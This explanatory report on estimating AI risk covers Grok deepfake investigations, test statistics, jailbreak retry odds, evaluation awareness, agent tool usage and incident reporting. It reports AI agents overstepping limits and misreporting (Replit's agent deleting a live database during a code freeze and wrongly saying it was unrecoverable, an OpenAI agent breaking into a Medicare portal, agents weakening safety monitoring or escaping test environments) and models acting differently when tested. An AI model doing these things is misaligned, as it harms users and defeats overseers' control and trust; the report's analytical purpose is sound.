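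They would also have had to test each version of Grok separately. A picture made in the standalone app stays private unless the user shares it, but @Grok posts its answer in a public thread. xAI's privacy assessment covered Grok in general but left out @Grok, reasoning that the account only gave access to existing functions and processed no new data. The commissioner disagreed because publishing a picture changes how it affects the person shown. Similarly, the "Edit Image" button used the same image model but made it easier to start from a stranger's photo.

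The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the system. xAI had considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the occasional creation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk given its safeguards. The commissioner found that the company hadn't considered what would happen if large numbers of users tried. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, it lets through about one harmful image in 100 attempts and about 30,000 in 3 million, so testing the filter alone isn't enough to estimate how many harmful images people will produce.

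X's reports to European regulators had a similar gap. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The article is an opinion piece based on a forthcoming study, but it fits the Canadian findings, where the assessment also left out the risks of combining the generator with the social network.

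#### What regulators have found so far

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent and by releasing the image generator without properly assessing its risks. The companies disagreed, arguing that users were primarily responsible for what they made. X said its measures had cut violations by about half, but the commissioner couldn't tell how many there had been before. The companies refused to suspend the image generator but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that their safeguards work (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

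Some of the images remained available after the January restrictions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. A few dozen examples can't show how often the new filters fail, but they do show that counting only newly generated images misses old ones that can still harm people.

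Other regulators haven't reached a conclusion. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reported no provisional findings about whether X adequately assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content. Ofcom had planned to run its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), opened separate investigations in February. The EU case is partly about whether X sent regulators a risk assessment of Grok's functions before introducing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. That case was still undecided in early December.

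## How do test results become an estimate of risk?

As the Grok case showed, the harm a system causes depends on its failure rate, but also on how often a dangerous situation arises and how much damage each failure does. Assessors have to find those last two numbers outside the test.

### From a failure rate to a loss

Suppose the invoice assistant handles 10,000 invoices a month, and 0.1% of them are malicious. Tests suggest that 5% of malicious invoices succeed, and a successful one costs the company €8,000 on average. All figures in this example are invented.

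expected monthly loss = invoices × malicious share × attack success rate × mean loss

= 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × €8,000 = €4,000

Ten malicious invoices arrive each month and 5% of them succeed, which is about one every two months on average. Only the 5% comes from testing the assistant. The company knows how many invoices it receives, but it has to estimate the malicious share from past fraud, which leaves out any fraud that nobody noticed. The mean loss depends heavily on how much the assistant can pay.

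The effect of a payment limit depends on how the losses are spread. Suppose 90% of successful frauds cost €2,000, 9% cost €20,000 and 1% cost €440,000, which gives the same mean of €8,000.

| What changes | Malicious invoices a month | Successful frauds a month | Mean loss | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.5 | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Payment limit of €20,000 | 10 | 0.5 | €3,800 | €1,900 |
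| Payment limit of €2,000 | 10 | 0.5 | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Malicious share rises to 1% | 100 | 5 | €8,000 | €40,000 |
| Attack success rate falls to 1% | 10 | 0.1 | €8,000 | €800 |
| Both of the last two changes | 100 | 1 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

In the last row, the company has switched to a model on which attacks succeed one-fifth as often, but its expected loss has doubled because fraudsters send ten times as many malicious invoices. The rows with a payment limit assume that a fraudster gets no more than the limit. A fraudster could get more by splitting one large bill into many small ones, unless the company also limits the total it pays each supplier.

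The inputs are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the malicious share is between 0.05% and 0.2% and the attack success rate is between 2% and 10%, the expected monthly loss without a payment limit is between €800 and €16,000.

The mean also doesn't show how large the rare losses can be. Without a payment limit, the company's expected loss is €48,000 a year. If the frauds succeed or fail independently, there is about a 6% chance that at least one €440,000 fraud succeeds in a given year. In years without one, losses average about €22,000. A company that budgeted €48,000 would have money left over in most years but could go bankrupt in a year when a €440,000 fraud succeeded.

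One remedy is to report the mean alongside the average loss in the worst 5% of years, which risk analysts call the conditional value-at-risk. Here it is about €480,000 without a payment limit and about €65,000 with a limit of €20,000. The limit halves the mean loss but cuts the loss in the worst years by more than four-fifths, which is a much stronger reason to have it.

### How much a clean test proves

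The company also wants to know how often the assistant makes ordinary mistakes. It runs the assistant on 300 invoices with known totals and finds no wrong payments. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1%. In other words, if the true error rate were 1%, a tester would still see 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. For *n* clean runs, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the limit as approximately 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A handy shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

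An error rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong payments a month at this company, so the clean test is less reassuring than it sounds. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. To rule out 0.01%, or one wrong payment a month, the company would need about 30,000 clean trials.

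The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 invoices came from only 12 templates, an assistant that read one invoice correctly would probably read the other 24 from that template correctly too. Kaur divides the number of runs by a correction factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 25 invoices per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. The 300 runs are then worth about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to just over 3%. This is an approximation, but it errs far less than ignoring the templates.

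Running one task 300 times has the same problem in a more extreme form. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating such runs as independent trials. It also points out that a reported 0% can't be turned into a limit without the number of runs, and might be a small number rounded down.

Even a large test that finds no harm may barely change what an assessor should believe. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and both seem equally likely. After 520 trials without harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. If the possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same trials would reduce it to about 7%. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare catastrophes.

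Kaur also shows how the seriousness of a mistake determines how much evidence is needed. Suppose someone considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. For them, 915 trials without a failure are enough to justify release. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000. At that point, limiting the damage a failure can do is more practical than adding test cases.

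### Errors over many steps

By the earlier formula for errors in a long task, an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each of 200 independent steps has about an 18% chance of making at least one. This figure doesn't measure how far an error spreads. If each error affects only its own step, the agent gets 0.2 steps wrong per task on average. If the first error spoils everything after it, as a wrong account number in a supplier's record might, the average is about 19 steps. The second agent therefore gets almost 100 times as many steps wrong, even though both have the same chance of making at least one error.

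In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how errors spread in practice. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether that code worked. Agents completed 95% of individual requests on average. If errors were independent, about 36% of chains would contain none (0.95²⁰), and the actual figure was 39%. But 51% of chains ended with working code, because agents had repaired some of their faults by the last request.

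The independence assumption no longer held after the first error. When an agent built on code that contained an undetected mistake, its next request failed about twice as often. When someone told the agents that a request had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of chains that ended with working code rose from 51% to 59%.

### Repeated attempts

A similar formula gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

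1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. This calculation applies only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

Cuadron and Gupta's results show how badly the formula can fail otherwise. The agents completed 51% of chains per attempt, so the formula predicts that they would complete more than 99% of chains at least once in eight attempts. They completed 71%. Some chains were too hard for them, and trying again didn't help. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for banking agents, found a similar pattern. In one setting, a model passed eight of 25 tasks on all eight attempts and failed another five every time.

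The same is true of attacks. Three hypothetical agents are each tested in many scenarios, and attacks on each agent succeed 1% of the time on the first attempt.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario has a 1% chance | The chance varies widely between scenarios | One scenario in 100 always fails and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 78% | 1% |

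The middle column uses a method from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which treats the odds for each case as draws from a beta distribution (here with parameters 0.5 and 49.5). A tester who makes one attempt per scenario can't tell the three agents apart. To find out which one the company has, the tester must repeat the attacks and report the results for each scenario. In the US hijacking tests, the odds also varied between attack goals. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

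The risk from repeated attempts also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. A tester runs the agent ten times from just before each milestone, and it fails every time. These results show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent's chance of completing the whole task in real use is at most 1% over 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

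The difference matters in a break-in because an intruder who is thrown out of the network by an alarm after every mistake needs one uninterrupted run of successes, while one who keeps a foothold needs only one success at each stage. Both figures also depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to pass any milestone in real use than from the tester's prepared starting point. The test doesn't check this assumption.

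### From test conditions to real use

All the calculations so far assume that the test is a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Kaur points out that without some such assumption, a test that finds no harm puts no upper bound on the rate of harm after release, because inputs missing from the test might cause harm.

Test cases can be too easy or too hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The prompts within each set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The sets can still be valid tests of attacks, since the real messages came mostly from ordinary users, but a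 failure rate on these prompts is weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

If the company knows how its test differs from its real work, it can correct for the difference. Suppose the assistant misreads 0.1% of typed invoices and 3% of handwritten ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 1.55%. If only one in twenty real invoices is handwritten, the error rate in actual use is about 0.25%, or roughly 25 errors a month instead of 155. The correction fails if the real invoices include a type that the test left out.

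The software and instructions around the model also change the result. A weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless because the model lacks the tools or time to finish the task. Testing without safeguards can make a product look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI tested agents on deliberately tricky office tasks, first without and then with its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. An assessor who used the first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would overstate the product's risk by a factor of about five, at least for tasks like these.

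Judge errors can distort the estimate just as much. When a judge's error rates are known, an assessor can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it flags 5.75% of all runs, the true rate of misconduct is 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 4%, the true rate is 2.3%, so lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point more than doubles the estimate. Judging can also be harder than it looks. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time.

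Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing a test's results with what happens after release, which is one way to find out whether the test predicts anything. They give the example of AI-written code that works but is often misunderstood by users. Monitoring could reveal this, and developers could then add a test of how easy the code is to read.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a test that closely resembles real use can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. It couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

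A year later, when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning still mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

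Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five had a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when observed and when unobserved. It also cites a 2026 study that found that models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But the danger is real in principle, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test.

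Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked those targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the test overstates the danger. The institute had not yet determined whether this was the reason when OpenAI published the card.

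OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Each model produced the next turn, and another model simulated the tools' replies. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs. This was far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

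The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed signs of recognising a test. Any bias that affects both models equally cancels out of the comparison. The reliability of the 0.063% rate depends on what the monitor missed and on how closely OpenAI's own engineering tasks resemble other people's work.

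When a test finds no failures, a cautious assessor can recalculate the upper limit on the failure rate without the runs in which the model recognised that it was being tested. If the model did so in half of 300 failure-free runs, 150 remain, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results rises from 1% to 2%. Even 2% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reported in a 2026 system card that rates of recognition in its Mythos 5 model were "significant, and not always verbalized".

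### What past logs can show about a changed agent

A company that already uses an agent has records of real work, with real suppliers and no tester in sight. Suppose it now wants to change the assistant. How much can the old records show about the new version? Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work this out by going through each recorded run and asking what would have happened under the change. There are three possible answers:

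- The agent would have done exactly the same. The record then gives the outcome.
- The agent would have stopped. The record gives the harm up to that point, and the company has to decide how to count the unfinished task.
- The agent would have continued in a different way. The record doesn't contain what came next, so the company needs similar past cases, new runs or a best-case and worst-case estimate.

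Suppose the company decides that the assistant must stop whenever it reaches a bill above €5,000. In one earlier run, the assistant sent the customer list to a stranger and also handled a €9,000 bill. The new rule would have prevented the leak only if the assistant had reached the bill before it sent the list. A log that records only "customer data leaked in this run" doesn't show the order of events, and thousands more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

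Zhao and colleagues measured how much this gap matters in a test environment where agents worked at a command line. With a record of when each harm occurred, they could show at 95% confidence that a change of this kind would keep harmful runs to at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%. The agent was no more dangerous in the second case, but an insurer or a cautious manager would have to treat it as if it were. Adding a time to each entry takes little work compared with running new tests, but it has to be planned before the records are needed.

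Changes that let the agent carry on are harder to assess. For two such changes, a log of 7,200 runs could narrow the share of harmful runs only to wide ranges:

| Change | From the log alone | With new runs from saved states | In live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The team had decided in advance to approve a change only if it kept harmful runs to 25% or less and met a minimum success rate. It couldn't decide either case from the log. But it had saved copies of the test environment during the original runs, so it could restart the agent from the point where the change would have affected its behaviour. These partial reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests, which were to reject the first change and approve the second. By a later estimate, the reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as a live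 test large enough to decide both cases.

Replacing the model is the worst case. When Zhao and colleagues reran the inputs from 99 recorded runs, the old model reproduced every run and a new model reproduced none. The old records still show what kinds of invoices arrive and how often fraudsters try, so the company can keep those parts of its estimate, but it has to measure the failure rate again.

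Risk estimates based on each agent's separate record can also be wrong when the agents work together. In one experiment, a second agent took over a task from a first, and both broke the rules in four times as many cases as multiplying their individual rates would predict. When the team tested the second agent from a clean start, 17.8% of runs were harmful, compared with 11.5% in the real handover, so that test overstated how often the agent would fail.

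These methods assume that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't adjust to the change in advance. The second assumption failed when the researchers announced a new restriction in the agent's instructions, and the agent gave up on tasks more often than predicted from the old records. The experiments used models from only one family, mostly in a single test environment, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight. The lesson about timing should apply widely because it follows from what a record contains, but the close match between reruns and live tests may not hold elsewhere.

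### Sorting agents into risk tiers

Many organisations have too many agents, and too few test results, to estimate a loss for each one. A scoring scheme is a quicker alternative. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, places an agent in one of three tiers based on an assessor's answers to a series of questions. Higher tiers call for stricter controls, from basic documentation in Tier 1 to outside validation and continuous monitoring in Tier 3.

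| Input | Scale | Effect on the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of what makes the system an agent | Six properties | None |
| Autonomy | Levels 1 to 5 | Level 5 means Tier 3, and levels 3 and 4 can lift a borderline case to Tier 2 |
| Twelve dimensions, such as reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act | 1 to 3 each | Any 3 means Tier 3, and any 2 means at least Tier 2 |
| Average of the twelve scores | 1 to 3 | Meant to separate Tiers 1 and 2 |
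| Additional factors, such as handling payments | Yes or no | None, but they affect the recommended controls |

In practice, the highest score decides the agent's tier. The twelve dimensions are also averaged with equal weight, but the average never affects the result, because it can reach the threshold of 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already puts the agent in Tier 2. The advantage of relying on the highest score is that eleven low scores can't offset one serious danger. Fina's framework, by contrast, averages its scores across four dimensions, so a risk that is severe in one of them can come out as moderate overall.

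Using the highest score makes the tiers poor at separating agents. Of the seven typical kinds of agent scored in the framework's guide, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none are in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types is in Tier 2.

One of the seven examples also shows how much the result depends on the assessor. The guide describes an agent that executes purchases and payments, but gives it 1 out of 3 for authority to act. The guide defines 1 as "read-only or advisory" and 3 as "full transaction execution authority". It therefore places the agent in Tier 2, although its written rule would put the agent in Tier 3. The invoice assistant also makes payments, so it would belong in Tier 3 too. Its tier would be the same whether its payment limit was €2,000 or €20,000 and whether fraudsters sent one malicious invoice a month or a hundred.

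ARC describes its example scores as illustrative and acknowledges that different users may score the same agent differently. It reports no test of how often assessors agree, and no evidence that agents in higher tiers cause more or larger losses. Several people could test agreement by independently scoring the same 50 agents, and a large company could test the tiers by comparing each tier's recorded losses after a year. Until someone runs these studies, a tier is useful for deciding which agents to examine first, but it can't replace an estimate of the losses an agent might cause.

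## What do incidents and usage data add?

Only one of the four numbers in the invoice assistant's loss estimate came from testing, and the other three depend on what happens after the company deploys it. For agents in general, an assessor needs to know how much people use them, with which tools and permissions, and what goes wrong outside the laboratory.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, explain that many emerging AI risks are hard to estimate because historical evidence is limited, models change quickly, and behaviour in tests doesn't always predict behaviour in use. Records from real use can add to the historical evidence and show how models behave outside tests, but they go out of date as models change.

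### What 177,000 tools show about use

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has the largest collection of data on agents' tools. It covers tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any agent that follows the standard. A bank's server, for example, might have one tool that reads a balance and another that sends money.

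Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't working servers with clearly described tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

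For 3,854 of the servers, Stein also had monthly download counts from two public software registries. Tools that act are a minority of those published but a majority of those downloaded:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

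Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. An invoice assistant belongs with business management, finance and customer service, which together account for 18% of tools and about 5% of server downloads. But the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, by Stein's count.

#### What a download doesn't measure

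A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every job could download the same server a thousand times a month, while another installs it once and uses it all year. The counts also leave out remotely hosted tools, private tools, and ready-made connectors in consumer chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Smithery's usage counts partly support this, because IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads from the public registries.

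The split between reading and acting has another weakness, because Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If an accounting server has two tools that read and eight that act, a company that uses it only to check balances still adds two perception tools and eight action tools to the count. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore better evidence of a growing hazard, meaning what installed agents could do, than of what they did.

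An agent's tools also don't show how closely anyone supervises it. One agent may need approval for each payment while another with the same tool needs none. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A company would most like to know how many agents have both a payment tool and permission to use it alone, but neither source gives that number.

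### The deleted database

Incidents can show how several weaknesses combine. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about the experience. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the application's live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

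The loss depended on several conditions. The agent worked directly on live data instead of a copy, and it had permission to delete. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so no software blocked the command. After the deletion, the agent's false report could have stopped a more trusting user from attempting the recovery.

Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones. That prevents the same harm even if the model is just as likely to ignore a freeze. A benchmark could have measured how often the model ignores a freeze, but the harm depended on how Replit had built the product. Stein similarly points out that agents that deleted live databases or exposed patient records had tools for taking irreversible actions.

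### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

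The dates in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account, show where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
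| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber-intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Public criticism concentrated on OpenAI's late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. However, more than two-thirds of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. Emailing on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, while monitoring that caught the breach as it happened could have eliminated the delay entirely. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information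 Age, 2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays on the Australian side too.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, which it had begun doing because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer. OpenAI also found that the agent had reached four Australian government systems in all.

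After an incident like this, a risk assessor can list the scenario by name instead of leaving it in the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of risks. An agent breaking into a government website during a research task is no longer just a theoretical possibility, but one case can't show how often it happens.

### Nineteen cases from one company

Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. OpenAI has also described agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring.

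Nineteen cases are enough to show that the Medicare breach was not an isolated event. Testers can also rebuild each situation in a sandbox and check whether a newer model repeats the mistake. But the cases can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. Nineteen cases in 20,000 long runs would be alarming, while 19 in 200 million would mean misbehaviour was rare, or that the company had found very little of it.

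A cluster of cases in May and June could mean that agents behaved worse in those months than later, but it could also reflect where OpenAI looked, because the Medicare case came from a search through older runs. A company that searches its records thoroughly will have more cases to publish than one that doesn't search, so the number of cases a developer publishes is a poor guide to the safety of its agents.

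Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. That is a guess about what monitoring missed, but if it is even roughly right, the published cases are a small fraction of the total and may not be typical.

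### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases collect incidents from many companies. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds them in news reports, and the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. Both are useful for finding hazards an assessor hasn't thought of. Their totals are much harder to use, because they rise when journalists become more interested in AI and when more people use it. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures in which the share of firms using AI grew from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. If the risk per firm using AI had stayed the same, the number of incidents at firms would still have more than doubled.

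Agents have spread faster. Downloads of the MCP servers that Stein tracked rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, a 175-fold increase. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, but if use grew at a similar rate, reports of agent incidents could have risen fiftyfold while the typical agent became safer.

What a count needs is a denominator, meaning a measure of how much opportunity there was for harm. Here are two invented payment agents:

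| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong payments reported | 12 | 3 |
| Reported per 1,000 payments | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Share of wrong payments that staff notice | 25% | 100% |
| Actual wrong payments per 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Agent A has four times as many reported errors as Agent B, but its reported error rate is one-fifth of B's. Counting unnoticed errors removes most of that advantage. A company that knew only the first three rows of the table would greatly overestimate how much safer A is.

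Reporting can also distort the mix of incidents. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, presented an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, in which 95% involved no attacker. OWASP's list of threats to agents, by contrast, consists mostly of attacks. A company can't use either proportion to divide its budget between preventing mistakes and preventing attacks, because the list reflects what security specialists look for, and the 169 incidents date from before most companies had agents that strangers could hijack. Victims of an attack may also keep quiet about it. As the Grok case showed, user reports can miss most of the harm even when the victims are private individuals with good reason to complain.

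Even a well-documented incident may have no agreed cause, as OWASP's conflicting labels for the Replit deletion showed. The agent generated a message to Lemkin saying that it had "panicked", but a model produces such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The sequence of tool calls, the permissions in force and the exact instructions are much better evidence, if someone has kept them.

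### What should count as an incident?

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their limits. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for these systems, which is the US government's preferred term for advanced AI.

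It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and they serve to define the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

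Applied to the invoice assistant, the definition covers less than a company might expect:

| Invented event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| It splits a large bill into small ones to avoid the payment limit | Yes |
| It tries to do so, but the bank's software blocks the payments | Probably a near-miss |
| It obeys hidden text in an invoice and sends out the customer list | No, because an attacker directed it |
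| It pays a sham supplier on an authorised employee's orders | No, if the employee counts as its operator |
| It misreads €1,840 as €7,840 and overpays | Unclear, since it broke no stated rule |

Leaving out hijacked agents makes sense if the aim is to learn whether agents stay within their limits when nobody attacks them, because including them would make the causes harder to separate. But the company loses its customer list whether or not the agent was hijacked, so it has to count such thefts somewhere else. The agencies note that a control incident, in which the agent is the source, can also be a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. The Medicare breach appears to be both.

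Small differences in wording can change the number of incidents counted. A press release from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The formal definition doesn't require real-world impacts and includes events that affect no outside party. An agent that disables a safeguard inside a sealed test environment could count under the formal definition but not under the press release's description.

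#### Recording and reporting

NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to prepare for incidents by setting criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Once agents are running, organisations should monitor them for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring works. After an incident, they should collect, keep and analyse the evidence, coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

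Near-misses are among the most useful data to include. If software blocks 50 forbidden payments for every one that gets through, a change in the agent's behaviour will show up much sooner in the blocked attempts than in the completed payments. But each organisation sets its own severity scores for now, so one company may rate an incident as serious when another would treat it as routine. The agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work.

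The counts will also depend on how models are monitored. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. If a monitor misses half of all incidents, the company's count will be half the true number, and only an independent check, such as having people read a random sample of runs, can reveal the error.

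NIST had gathered views on these problems at a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its report, IR 8621, covers a broader range of events than the October definition, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to the summary in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report calls for updates to the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and new resources to help model developers prepare. It also identifies a need for further work on monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

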